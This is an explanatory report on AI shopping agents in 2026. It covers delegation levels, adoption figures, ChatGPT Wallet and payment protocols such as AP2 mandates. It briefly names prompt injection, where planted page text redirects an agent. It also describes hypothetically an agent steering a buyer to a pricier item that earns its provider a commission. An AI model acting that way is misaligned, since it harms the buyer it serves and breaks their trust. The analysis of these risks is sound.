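# AI agents that buy: autonomous purchasing and the delegation of economic decisions

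## What does it mean for an AI agent to buy something?

A purchasing agent is an AI system that carries out some or all of the steps of a purchase for someone else, including payment if it has permission. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for and whose money it spends. Most current purchasing agents run on a large language model, a program that learns from huge quantities of text how to interpret requests and write replies. Chatbots such as ChatGPT also run on these models. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief by Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), describes a chatbot as returning text and waiting for the next prompt, and an agent as receiving a goal and choosing its own actions.

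The agent runs in a loop. The model reads the request and works out a first step. Surrounding software turns that step into an action, such as a search or a click, and passes the result back to the model, which works out the next step. According to *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a paper from the DRCF, a forum of four UK regulators, the loop depends on planning, the use of other software, and memory of earlier actions and conversations.

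The main appeal of buying through an agent is saved effort. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect agents to sharply reduce transaction costs, the time and trouble of finding, comparing and haggling. In *The Agentic Economy*, Rothschild (2025) expects the gain to come from easier communication. Explaining what you want to a business takes work, so people approach only a few, and an assistant that did the explaining would let them reach many more sellers. Both are predictions about an economy in which agents are common.

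### The steps of a purchase

Suppose a person asks for wireless headphones under $150. Someone has to state the need more precisely, because the request leaves open whether the headphones should be in-ear or over-ear, whether the $150 includes delivery, and whether a refurbished pair is acceptable. Someone then has to search the shops they can reach, compare the results on price, battery life, reviews and return terms, and choose one pair from one seller. They may also negotiate, though in ordinary retail this seldom goes beyond trying a discount code. Authorising means giving permission to spend the money on this item, and paying means handing over the card details or a substitute for them. If the headphones are uncomfortable or never arrive, someone has to send them back, chase the refund, or ask the bank for a chargeback, which reverses a disputed card payment.

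A buyer can hand over any of these steps and keep the rest. One person might read the reviews, choose an exact model, and have the agent find the cheapest reliable seller and pay. Another might leave all the reading to the agent and then buy the chosen pair themselves. An agent can also be used only after the sale. The DRCF describes assistants that fill in cancellation forms, track deadlines and keep records of what the customer agreed to.

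A person shopping alone chooses a product and authorises its purchase with one click, so the two are easy to confuse. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) distinguishes how well a product fits someone from how far an agent may go towards buying it without asking. Besides fit, the paper names four factors that affect permission: whether the product information resolves the buyer's actual concern, whether the buyer can undo the purchase, how the price compares with that buyer's own limit, and whether there is real time pressure. A $145 pair of headphones may be exactly to someone's taste, but if the sale is final and the product page doesn't show whether they work with the buyer's phone, the buyer would probably still want the agent to ask first.

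### Four degrees of delegation

How much a buyer has delegated depends mainly on who makes the final choice and when the buyer gives permission to spend.

| What the agent does | The headphones | Final choice | Permission to spend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recommends | The agent lists a few suitable pairs; the person visits a shop's site and buys one | Person | Person, at the checkout |
| Fills the basket | The agent picks a pair, enters the address and stops at the checkout | Person, by confirming or refusing | Person, for this one order |
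| Buys within limits | The agent orders a returnable pair under $150 and reports afterwards | Agent | Person, in advance, through the limits |
| Holds a budget | Nobody asks for headphones; the agent notices that the old pair is failing and replaces it from a monthly allowance | Agent, including whether to buy at all | Person, in advance, for the whole budget |

In a delegated purchase, the agent rather than the principal makes the final choice or places the order. The first clear case is an agent that buys within limits the person has set. If the agent only fills a basket, the person still has to approve the order, although someone who confirms every basket unread is in practice letting the agent choose. Moving from limits to a budget is a bigger step than it may seem, because the agent then also decides what kind of product to buy, such as headphones, which the person had previously decided.

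Other scales divide the range differently because they measure something else. In their 2026 annual letter, reported by Retail Dive, the founders of the payments company Stripe described five levels based on how much the buyer has to specify. At the second level, the buyer describes a situation instead of listing product features. At the fifth, an agent buys a child's school supplies without being asked, using the calendar and past budgets. The founders placed the industry "hovering on the edge of levels 1 and 2". The DRCF's five levels cover AI agents of every kind, including ones that file expense claims, and run from a "tool", which only responds, to an "autonomous actor", which manages resources with little human help. In March 2026, the DRCF put most deployments at the second and third levels, where a system either proposes actions or completes a bounded task once someone has authorised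 it.

The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) described early shopping agents that search, compare and take simple actions once the user confirms. Then, in November 2026, OpenAI introduced a "Wallet" that lets agents pay up to limits the customer sets, as Wahba (2026) reports in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*. Most deployed systems still ask the buyer to approve each purchase, but only partly because of technical limits. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that an agent's degree of autonomy is a design choice, and that the developer, the company deploying the agent or the user may make it.

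People also tend to say they want an agent to fill the basket but leave the purchase to them. Shimizu and colleagues cite a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase on its own. In their own study, fifteen annotators played the shopper in 270 clothing and hotel cases and decided whether the agent should not buy, confirm first or buy automatically. They chose "confirm first" most often, though they often disagreed about particular cases. Nobody was spending their own money, so this is weak evidence of what people will tolerate after a year of using such an agent, but it does suggest that a single setting will not suit everyone.

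### The parties and what they want

The principal wants suitable headphones at a decent price, with little effort and a way to undo the purchase if something goes wrong. At least four other parties have a stake in the order.

The assistant provider is the company that supplies the agent, such as OpenAI, Meta or Perplexity. It wants people to keep using the agent. It may earn money from commissions on sales, advertising, what it learns about its users, or subscriptions, which are the only one of these sources that comes openly from the buyer.

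Sellers want the sale, but they also make money from what customers notice on the way to the checkout, such as advertisements and the accessories next to the headphones. An agent that goes straight to one product skips all that. Some retail sites accept customers' agents while others, including Amazon, block them, as Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026) describes. Many retailers are also building their own assistants. Walmart has reported that users of its assistant, Sparky, spend 35% more per order than its average customer, according to Wahba. This doesn't prove that Sparky raises spending, since people planning a large order may simply be more likely to use it. But it does show that retailers track spending per order, which they want to increase and a buyer with a $150 limit wants to keep down.

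A card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, carries payment messages between the buyer's bank and the seller's bank and writes the rules for disputes. It collects fees on these payments, so it has reason to welcome purchases by agents as long as they don't bring many disputes. Visa, Mastercard and American Express all connect to OpenAI's Wallet. The bank that issued the buyer's card approves or declines each payment within seconds, and the customer contacts it when a charge looks wrong. It earns money when people use their cards and can lose money to fraud, so it needs to distinguish a purchase the customer allowed from a theft. An order that software places at three in the morning, with a shop the customer has never used, looks much like theft. Payment tokens (restricted substitutes for a card number) and mandates (checkable records of what the buyer authorised) are attempts to show which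 purchases the customer allowed.

One company may have several of these roles. Amazon runs both a shop and a shopping agent, and American Express both runs a card network and issues cards.

### The principal-agent problem

When one party acts for another, the one acting may have different aims or know things the other does not. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. A common example is an estate agent on a percentage fee, who gains little from waiting another month for a slightly better price and so may advise the owner to accept the first reasonable offer. The owner can't easily tell whether the advice was good.

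Suppose a buyer asks an AI agent for headphones under $150. Two pairs would suit the buyer equally well, one at $119 and one at $145, and the seller of the more expensive pair pays the agent's provider a 5% commission. The agent orders the $145 pair. The provider gains $7.25 and the buyer is $26 worse off, though the order follows the buyer's instructions. The buyer could discover the loss only by repeating the search they had delegated. MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy, describes a similar case in which a customer is pleased with a deal but can't know whether it was the best offer or whether the agent favours sponsored products. Genasci Smith and colleagues add that disclosing a conflict of interest does little for a buyer who never sees the options the agent passed over.

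Their main example is Amazon's "Buy for Me", an agent launched in April 2025 that buys from other companies' websites without the shopper leaving the Amazon app. Amazon folded it into "Alexa for Shopping" in May 2026. The service widens the shopper's choice, but it also keeps the shopper in the app and gives Amazon data on purchases from its competitors. Amazon does not tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's products against the alternatives. This is a reasonable argument about incentives, but it is not evidence that the agent has steered anyone.

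A software agent complicates the classic picture because software gains nothing from a commission. Its behaviour comes from the provider's training and instructions, so there are two delegations, from the buyer to the provider and from the provider to the model, and either can go wrong without the other. A provider might deliberately favour its partners, or a loyal provider might unintentionally train a model that overrates products with long descriptions. Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, by Sally Hubbard, distinguishes alignment, which concerns whether an AI system does what people intend, from the law of agency, which concerns whom it represents. Lawyers and estate agents owe duties to their clients, and Hubbard argues that policymakers have to decide whether AI agents must put their users first too.

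The agent also lacks information, so it can serve the buyer badly even without a conflict of interest. An agent shopping for headphones doesn't know that the buyer wears glasses and finds tight pairs painful unless it asks. Wahba reports that when Visa sent 22 agents shopping in autumn 2026, many misread what the customer wanted or failed to ask the question that would have settled it.

One response is to narrow what the agent may do. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) reviews theoretical work which finds that suitable constraints can make a delegated search close to efficient even when the searcher's incentives differ from the principal's. The $150 ceiling is one such constraint. It limits how much the buyer can lose on the order, but it doesn't affect the choice between the $119 pair and the $145 pair. A tighter instruction, such as the cheapest pair with thirty-day returns and a given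 battery life, would determine that choice, but writing it requires some of the knowledge of the headphone market that the buyer hoped to avoid acquiring.

### Older ways of delegating a purchase

People delegated payments and purchases long before language models existed. A standing order tells a bank to pay a fixed sum to a named party on fixed dates, so the bank has nothing to decide. Automatic restocking adds a condition, such as ordering forty more boxes of printer paper from the usual supplier when the stock falls to ten. The timing and sometimes the quantity vary, but a person has already picked the product and the seller.

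The software agents of the 1990s were more ambitious. BargainFinder took the name of a music CD and looked up its price at nine or more online shops. A third of the shops it queried blocked it, many of them unwilling to compete on price alone, while about as many smaller merchants asked to join. Kasbah, from the MIT Media Lab, haggled for its users, who set a starting bid, a ceiling and a deadline, and picked one of three bidding strategies. An "anxious" agent raised its bid linearly, a "cool-headed" one quadratically, and a "frugal" one exponentially, so users could work out in advance what their agent would do. If the starting bid is $90 and the bid reaches a ceiling of $150 on the last of ten days, then after t days the anxious agent bids 90 + 60(t/10) dollars and the cool-headed agent bids 90 + 60(t/10)² dollars. On day five, they offer $120 and $105.

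These systems mostly stopped before payment. A table in *Agent Applications* compares seven of them, including BargainFinder and Kasbah, across six stages of buying. None is marked for purchase and delivery or for service afterwards.

Algorithmic trading involves a high degree of delegation. Programs buy and sell on financial markets without a person approving each order, within limits on how much they may hold or lose. These markets are unusually orderly. One share of a company is the same as the next, the exchange has rules for everyone who trades on it, and price is the main thing to compare. Headphones, by contrast, differ in fit, sound and durability, and the shops that sell them differ too.

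Language models change what instructions a buyer can give and which shops an agent can buy from. According to the Competition and Markets Authority, traditional automation follows predefined rules, whereas newer agents may judge for themselves when to act, when to seek confirmation and how to balance competing objectives. A buyer can ask for "something decent for the train, under $150" and get a usable answer. In the 1990s, programmers had to write much of the code for reading each shop's pages by hand, so an agent could use only the shops on its list. A language model can read an unfamiliar page, so the headphones may come from a shop that neither the buyer nor the assistant provider has ever dealt with. This also exposes the agent to prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants text on a page to redirect the agent.

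Both changes move decisions from the person who writes the instruction to the system that carries it out. An agent shopping for headphones may well have to decide whether a refurbished pair is acceptable, a question that never arises with the rule for restocking paper. If the agent doesn't ask first, the buyer will find out what it decided when the parcel arrives.

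## How much do agents buy today, and what is forecast?

Purchasing agents placed well under 1% of US online orders from Black Friday to Cyber Monday in 2026 (November 27 to 30). One agent, less than three months old, placed about half of the agent orders. The total was growing very fast from almost nothing. Published figures often give a different impression because the companies that publish them count different things.

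Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a page of live data from a company that screens online orders for fraud, distinguishes three measures. Agentic orders are orders that an agent placed. AI-referred traffic is people who click through to a shop from an AI assistant. AI-influenced sales are purchases in which AI played any part. If someone asks ChatGPT about headphones, follows a link and pays at the shop, the visit counts as AI-referred and the sale as AI-influenced, but the order is not agentic because the person placed it.

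### Instant Checkout

OpenAI made the first large attempt to sell goods inside a chatbot. It launched Instant Checkout on September 29, 2025, with the online marketplace Etsy as its first partner (Vaughn). US users could ask ChatGPT for a product, look through the suggestions, confirm the delivery details and pay without leaving the conversation. The seller shipped the goods and handled any returns. Fortune (2025) reported that more than a million merchants on Shopify, which runs online shops for other businesses, would soon join.

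On March 3, 2026, Shopify's president told investors that only around a dozen of the company's merchants were selling through AI tools, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. OpenAI removed Instant Checkout from ChatGPT the next day.

One reason was the fee OpenAI charged merchants, which was 4% of each sale, or $6 on a $150 pair of headphones. *Visa thinks it's a great idea for AI agents to shop* (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026) reports that merchants found this too expensive and that the process was prone to errors. Instant Checkout also lacked many ordinary shop functions, and Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT's Instant Checkout* (2026) concludes that it "never got there". As of February 2026, OpenAI had no system for collecting state sales taxes, according to The Keyword. In October 2025, an executive at a large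 retailer had listed other requirements, including live stock levels, coupons, loyalty points and collection from a store.

The best evidence about shoppers comes from Walmart. Its executive Daniel Danker said that products sold directly inside ChatGPT had a conversion rate (the share of visits that end in a purchase) only a third of that for products that required a click through to Walmart's site. Danker attributed this to the feature buying one item at a time. Customers who already had things in their Walmart basket didn't want a separate order, and some feared that five items would arrive in five boxes. The comparison wasn't a controlled experiment, and the products sold in each way may have differed, but such a large gap is hard to explain by product differences alone.

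Walmart replaced Instant Checkout with its own app inside ChatGPT, which runs Sparky and connects to the customer's Walmart account, loyalty benefits and payment details. Other retailers built apps too, though Forrester, a market research company, found that most of them still send customers to their own sites to pay. Retailers can sell customers other products there. Marshal Cohen, a retail adviser at the research company Circana, told Modern Retail that a seller becomes a mere supplier of commodities if someone else controls the sale.

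The failure of Instant Checkout doesn't show that delegated buying fails, because its users still chose the product and approved the order themselves. They delegated little more than filling in the payment form. Online shops have already made paying very easy, as the Chinese commentary account 25号观察 (2026) points out in *美国黑五消费*. Deciding what to buy takes longer, and Instant Checkout left that to its users.

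### Muse, Dots and the retailers' own agents

In June 2026, Visa connected its payment network to ChatGPT, so an agent could in principle buy from any merchant that accepts Visa cards. In an interview published that month, an executive at the payments company Adyen described the industry as barely above zero (PYMNTS, *Adyen on Agentic Commerce*, 2026).

On September 8, Meta introduced Muse, a free personal assistant that can operate a computer and run errands. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on October 21 that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had signed up. Downloads had passed 20 million by late November, according to *Meta's Muse Won Black Friday* (Faisal, 2026). Running an agent costs more than running a chatbot, and Meta hopes to cover the cost with transaction fees from the purchases Muse makes, according to *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*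 (Landymore, 2026).

Muse doesn't need sellers to sign up. It opens a shop's ordinary web page, puts the item in the basket, fills in the forms and pays, as a person would, so it can buy from any shop that doesn't block it. Amazon blocks it. Instant Checkout could sell only what enrolled merchants offered. This difference probably explains much of the shift Forter saw in how agents place orders. In the week of September 7, only 15% of the agent orders it saw went through shops' own pages. The rest used protocols, which are shared technical rules for passing an order directly to a shop's systems. By the week of November 23, the share going through shops' own pages had reached 80%.

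OpenAI announced personal agents called Dots on September 29 as a rival to Muse (Bisaha, 2026, *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping*). Dots can browse, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. OpenAI first offered them only on its more expensive plans, then opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month on December 2. That was two days after Cyber Monday, so Dots had little chance to affect the holiday figures.

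Amazon can offer its shopping agents to customers it already has. Wahba reports that the consulting firm Kearney credited Amazon's assistant with $12 billion of incremental sales in 2025, about 2% of Amazon's business. Incremental sales are those that would not have happened otherwise, which is difficult to establish from outside the company. The figure describes sales the assistant supported, and most of those customers may well have placed the orders themselves.

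In China, Alibaba's payments affiliate Alipay has launched a protocol for payments by agents, and people can shop through Alibaba's Qwen app. Forrester cites a reported 300 million monthly users for Qwen as of December 2025, but that figure covers everyone who uses the app, whether or not they shop through it.

### The 2026 holiday weekend

The payments company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders placed by agents from Black Friday to Cyber Monday, according to Landymore, who cites the New York Times. Over the same weekend in 2025, Stripe processed $40 billion in payments of every kind. Agents' share was around 0.05%, and probably a little less if Stripe's total has grown since. These agents pay through Link, Stripe's digital wallet. Konrad (2026), in *Data*, reported in October that OpenAI wasn't yet using Link for purchases by agents, so the $20 million may leave out orders placed by ChatGPT.

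Other estimates of agents' share of purchases vary widely. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) puts it at one order in 6,150, or about 0.016%. 25号观察 gives 0.4% of transactions and 0.2% of spending. These two figures seem inconsistent with Forter's data, in which the average agent order ($218) is more than twice the average direct purchase ($98). At those prices, 0.4% of orders would make up roughly 0.9% of spending, so the shares and the averages must describe different sets of purchases. The estimates differ by a factor of 25, which is too much to support a precise claim, but all are below 1%.

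The growth figures are very large, mainly because the starting point was so low. Forter counted 197 times as many agent orders as in the 2025 peak season. Stripe reported that spending through agents reached 115 times its September 1 level and passed $1 billion on an annualised basis, according to FinWave Japan's *Stripe、BFCMのAIエージェント購買額は9月1日比115倍 小売・旅行が中心* (2026). An annualised figure scales a short period up to a year, so it overstates yearly spending if that period is the busiest shopping weekend. $1 billion a year is about $2.7 million a day, and one 115th of that is roughly $24,000, so agents using Stripe were spending perhaps a few tens of thousands of dollars a day worldwide at the start of September.

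Forter's figures show which agents placed the orders in the week of Black Friday.

| Agent | Share of agent orders, November 23–29 | Average order, September–November | How it checks out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Muse (Meta) | 53% | $229 | Shop's own pages |
| Grok (xAI) | 19% | $283 | Shop's own pages |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 18% | $238 | Protocol |
| Instinct (a startup) | 6% | $230 | Shop's own pages |
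| ChatGPT Agent (OpenAI) | 2% | $235 | Shop's own pages |
| Google | 2% | $116 | Protocol |

These shares come from the merchants that use Forter, and another network might give a different ranking. They also cover every order an agent placed, whether or not a person approved it first. In June, Visa expected most purchases to include a notification at first, asking the customer to approve. Agents must therefore have made the final choice in fewer orders than they placed, and possibly far fewer.

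People used agents for fairly expensive things. In the first half of November, flights, travel and accommodation made up more than 40% of spending through agents on Stripe. Retail goods became the largest category during the sales and reached 63% on Black Friday. On Forter's network over the autumn, travel orders averaged $509 and food deliveries $119. A few large orders raised the averages a lot, since 72% of agent orders came to under $200 and 4% to over $1,000. 25号观察 attributes the expensive purchases to the effort agents save, because buying tissues takes a minute while choosing a $2,000 computer can take hours. Early users may also be richer than other shoppers, and the order data can't separate the two explanations.

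On Stripe, 41% of the people who bought through an agent that weekend were doing it for the first time, and the rest had done it before. Ernie Tedeschi, Stripe's head of economic research, told the New York Times that people who use agents "seem to be coming back", and described agents as "a three-month-old technology". Brian Stempeck, a cofounder of Evertune, which tracks how AI models portray brands, called the growth "definitely disappointing".

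### Clicks and influence

Far more people used AI to decide what to buy. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that visits to US retail sites from AI sources rose 91% in a year. Those visits were 72% more likely than others to end in a purchase, up from 17% a year earlier. If 3 in 100 ordinary visits led to a sale, about 5 in 100 visits from AI sources would. This is partly because someone who has used a chatbot to compare headphones is closer to buying when they reach the shop, so the chatbot didn't necessarily cause the sale.

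Even visits from AI assistants make up less than 1% of traffic to retailers' sites, according to an analysis by the consulting firm Bain that Wahba cites. Together with Adobe's conversion figure, this suggests that fewer than roughly 2% of online purchases followed a click from an AI assistant.

Figures for the sales that AI influences are much larger. The software company Salesforce credited AI and agents with influencing $14.2 billion of online sales worldwide on Black Friday 2025, including $3 billion in the US, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *AI Helps Drive Record $11.8B in Black Friday Online Spending*. The US figure would be about a quarter of the $11.8 billion that Americans spent online that day. That is far more than clicks from chatbots could explain, so the measure presumably also includes AI on retailers' own sites. It may help retailers decide where to invest,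 but as an estimate of what agents buy, it is too high by a factor of hundreds.

The Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026) reports that sales grew 69% faster at brands with their own AI shopping agents than at traditional retailers over the 2026 holiday week. Companies that installed such agents early may already have been growing faster.

### Buying for companies, and buying by software

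Mastercard has announced that agents will also be able to buy services for companies. In its example, a coffee shop authorises an agent to buy what it needs from web and advertising providers to promote its launch. Konrad found agents made for work, such as Skydive and Town, among the roughly 200 that were using Stripe's Link in October, up from about 70 when Stripe analysed agents' spending in September.

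An agent may also need to buy something to finish its own task. For example, a company's agent writing a report on the headphone market may find that the best sales data is behind a paywall. It could ask an employee to subscribe, or it could buy access itself and carry on. EconoTimes' *Stripe Lets AI Agents Pay for Software Tools With Link Balances* reports that Stripe began letting agents pay for software tools from a balance held in Link in December 2026, and that other companies are developing payment systems for agents that need data, software or computing power. Nothing physical arrives after such a purchase, and often nobody notices a bad one until the company reads the bill.

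These products handle payment. They don't help large companies negotiate price, delivery dates and payment terms with suppliers, which is also part of procurement and sometimes takes weeks.

### What people say they would allow

Survey results depend heavily on how much of the shopping the question hands to AI. Boston Consulting Group surveyed 2,532 people in 2025 and found 81% inclined to use "agentic commerce tools", as Payments Dive reports. That phrase covers everything from comparing prices to placing orders, and respondents were not committing to use any of the tools. Wahba reports on two narrower questions, finding that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task but only 23% trusted it to handle transactions for them. The share was lower still, at one in ten, in the survey that Shimizu and colleagues cite, because that question left the whole purchase to the agent.

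People's reported use of answer engines such as ChatGPT fits the lower numbers. Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back* describes a March 2026 survey of the company's online panel in the US, UK and Canada. Completing a purchase ranked last among the uses, while asking general questions and researching products ranked first. The panel included only regular users, who should be the most willing to try buying this way.

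Before Black Friday, the National Retail Federation, a US trade association, found that 59% of shoppers planned to use AI for their holiday shopping that weekend, according to Bisaha. Manic reports that more than half did use it to choose what to buy. The Agile Brand Guide reports that only one in five start their shopping with AI, a stricter measure because it excludes people who turn to a chatbot later, for example to check a price. These figures are all consistent with agents placing fewer than 1% of orders, because shoppers can use AI and still place their orders themselves.

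### The forecasts

The best-known forecast comes from McKinsey, a consulting firm that advises retailers and banks. In October 2025 it estimated that retail sales through agents could reach as much as $1 trillion a year in the US by 2030, and $3 trillion to $5 trillion worldwide. The estimate covers only goods, so it excludes flights and hotels, which were the largest category on Stripe in early November. It also depends on changes that had not happened by then, including new ways for customers to authorise an agent's spending.

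Suppose that agents now spend about $10 billion a year in total, ten times what they spend through Stripe. If the forecast of $1 trillion in 2030 counts only orders that agents place themselves, their spending would have to more than triple every year for four years to reach it. New technologies have sometimes grown that fast, but three months of data from a new product are a poor basis for assuming that agent spending will. If the forecast also includes purchases that AI only influenced, it is far easier to meet, and we can learn much less from it about delegation.

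Before the 2026 holiday season, Salesforce projected that AI would drive $75.8 billion, or 21%, of an expected $357 billion in worldwide online spending over the holiday week. International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026) compares this with the under 1% of transactions that agents completed and concludes that the technology fell short of expectations. The comparison is a little unfair, because "drive" covers purchases that AI influenced as well as orders that agents placed. However, Salesforce sells AI agents to retailers, so it benefits from a broad definition.

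Some predictions about the details have also been wrong. In early 2026, Payments Dive expected agents to begin with cheap staples such as milk, toothpaste and cat litter, because mistakes there would cost little. Buyers instead turned to agents for travel and for goods averaging about $250, where agents save more effort but mistakes can cost more. After Amazon agreed in February to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* suggested that the two might dominate the market. Muse didn't exist then, but nine months later it was placing more than twice as many orders as OpenAI's agents on Forter's network.

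The boldest short-term forecast is for the next holiday season. Ndidi Oteh, who runs Accenture Song, the marketing arm of the consulting firm Accenture, said that agents made less than 1% of US purchases over the 2026 weekend and could make 10% in 2027 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption*). Accenture Song advises companies on how to sell through agents. To reach 10%, agents' share of orders would have to grow 25-fold in a year if it started at 0.4%, or more than 600-fold if it started at one in 6,150.

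## How does an agent pay, and what limits can be set?

An agent can order and pay for a pair of headphones by operating the shop's website as a person would, or by sending the order straight to the shop's computers in an agreed format. Buyers can limit spending either way, but the reliability of a limit depends on who enforces it. If the agent enforces its own $150 ceiling, the ceiling fails when the agent misreads a price or an attacker takes control of the agent. Stronger limits rely instead on the card network, the bank, the shop, or the payment processor that collects the shop's card payments.

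### Two routes to the checkout

Muse and OpenAI's Dots shop through ordinary web pages, so the shop doesn't have to build anything for them. But shops design those pages for people, and many try to keep bots out. Mastercard's developer guide *Level 3 Agentic Commerce* describes two common problems: an agent may run into the puzzles and rate limits meant for malicious bots, and it may fail when the shop changes a page's layout.

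The other route is a structured interface, which accepts an order as labelled data such as product, quantity and address. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and Stripe, works this way. Under OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec*, ChatGPT and the shop share a "checkout session", a record of the basket, the delivery and the payment. ChatGPT opens a session with the headphones in it, and the shop replies with the price, the delivery options and any errors. If the buyer wants faster delivery, ChatGPT updates the session and the shop sends a new total. The total is labelled, so the agent never has to work out which number on a page is the final price. When the buyer clicks "Buy", ChatGPT completes the session.

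Limits can be built into the payment itself. Suppose the headphones cost $119, or $128.52 with tax. Under OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, OpenAI sends the card details to the shop's payment processor with an "allowance" that permits one payment of up to $128.52, to this shop, for this checkout session, before a stated time. The processor returns a payment token, which OpenAI passes to the shop, and the shop uses it to collect the money. A thief who copied the token couldn't spend it at another shop or use it for a second order. The limits hold even if the model misbehaves, because the processor checks them. PayPal, for example, describes how its Braintree service validates the allowance before issuing a token. The shop remains the seller and handles refunds and chargebacks.

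Google and Shopify unveiled a competing standard, the Universal Commerce Protocol, in January 2026, according to No Hacks, a podcast about websites. Many of the protocols do different jobs. An explainer from Eco, a stablecoin company, places the Universal Commerce Protocol and the standard it competes with at the checkout stage, while other protocols handle permission or move the money. A single purchase might use the Universal Commerce Protocol to agree on the basket, Google's Agent Payments Protocol to show that the buyer authorized the purchase, and a card network to pay.

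In July 2026, after Instant Checkout had ended, OpenAI still documented a version of structured checkout for apps inside ChatGPT. The buyer approves the amount on a payment sheet, and ChatGPT sends a token to the app's server. But OpenAI chose ordinary web pages for its newer agents.

### Buying the headphones with ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet on November 13, 2026. The buyer first adds a card by typing its number into a secure form outside the conversation with the agent. *OpenAI, 에이전트가 실제 카드번호 없이 결제하는 ChatGPT Wallet 출시* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of OpenAI's announcement, help pages and terms, explains that a payment processor receives the number. OpenAI gets a token for the card and a few details such as its last four digits. Because the agent never has the card number, an attacker can't trick the agent into revealing it. The bank may also ask the buyer to enter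 a code or approve the link in the bank's app.

The buyer then asks a dot (OpenAI's name for each of these agents) for wireless headphones under $150. The dot picks a pair and fills in the shop's checkout up to the payment step. An approval screen shows the shop, the item, the total, the card, the delivery details and the terms of any repeat payment. The buyer taps "Approve" and passes a security check such as Face ID or a fingerprint scan.

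The total is worth checking because the listed price often leaves out tax or delivery. In OpenAI's demonstration video, a suggested gift set costs $59.97 before tax and $66.30 on the approval screen. The same percentage increase would bring a $145 pair of headphones to about $160, over the buyer's limit if that limit was meant to include tax and delivery.

After approval, the card network creates a payment token with its own card number, security code and expiry date. The dot enters these into the shop's normal card form, so the shop needs no special connection to OpenAI. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* that the real card details stay hidden from both the shop and the agent. Under the Wallet's terms, approval covers only what was on the screen. If the shop raises the price from $119 to $139 before the payment goes through, the dot should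 ask again.

If the headphones arrive broken, the buyer goes to the shop, which handles returns and refunds. If that fails, the buyer can dispute the charge with the bank that issued the card. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) reports that buyers keep their card's existing protection for eligible disputes, such as those over defective goods. The shop's receipt may show the last four digits of the token rather than the card's, so a buyer who searches their orders by card number may not find the right one.

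At launch, the Wallet was available only to adults in the US who subscribed to ChatGPT Pro and had an eligible US credit card, not a debit card. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) presents the restricted launch as a way to learn before expanding. So few people were eligible that the Wallet probably contributed little to the Black Friday figures two weeks later.

Buyers also couldn't set a spending limit and then leave the agent to shop. Wahba describes agents paying up to limits the customer sets, which fits OpenAI's plans better than the product it launched. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects people eventually to "delegate purchases entirely to their agent" by approving limits on amounts, categories or time periods in advance. Until then, the agent fills the basket and the buyer approves each order,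 which puts the Wallet in the second row of the delegation table in the first section.

### Identifying the agent

An order can fail even after the buyer approves it, because the shop's firewall may block the agent or its fraud software may reject the payment. A dot works from a computer in the cloud, so its visit can look quite different from a visit by a customer at home. Park describes two checks that OpenAI's guide for businesses recommends. The shop should make sure that its firewall accepts requests signed with Web Bot Auth, a method for proving which service sent an automated request, and that its fraud software reads the user information that comes with each request. OpenAI is working with Forter and other fraud-screening companies on the same problem.

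The card networks have their own schemes. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol has agents sign their requests so that a shop can tell them from anonymous bots. Mastercard's Agent Pay registers agents and issues tokens for them to pay with. ChatGPT Wallet is the first product to use American Express's programme, Agentic Commerce Experiences.

Identifying an agent helps a shop turn away impostors and helps a bank distinguish the agent's order from one placed with a stolen card. But a shop that knows a request came from Meta or OpenAI still doesn't know whether the buyer wanted this pair of headphones at this price. A mandate is supposed to supply that information.

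### Signed mandates

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for its passwordless sign-in standards. AP2 records permission in digitally signed mandates. Software signs each mandate with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and whether it has been changed since.

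The first version of AP2 had three mandates, and many descriptions still use them. According to *Agents of Commerce*, an intent mandate set out the buyer's rules, such as a maximum price, size and colour. A cart mandate recorded the exact items, price and shipping details. A payment mandate showed the card network and banks that an AI agent was involved, according to Vellum's *Google's AP2*.

The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two mandates, one for the checkout and one for the payment. Each can be open, meaning it contains conditions, or closed, meaning it covers a specific order. The open checkout mandate roughly corresponds to the old intent mandate, and the closed checkout mandate to the old cart mandate.

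| Mandate | What it records | Who signs | Who checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open checkout | Acceptable products, quantities and shops | Buyer, in advance | Shop |
| Closed checkout | The exact order, tied to an offer the shop has signed | Buyer if present, otherwise the agent | Shop |
| Open payment | Limits on the amount, payee, card, dates and so on | Buyer, in advance | Credential provider, card network and payment processor |
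| Closed payment | The exact amount, payee and card | Buyer if present, otherwise the agent | Credential provider, card network and payment processor |

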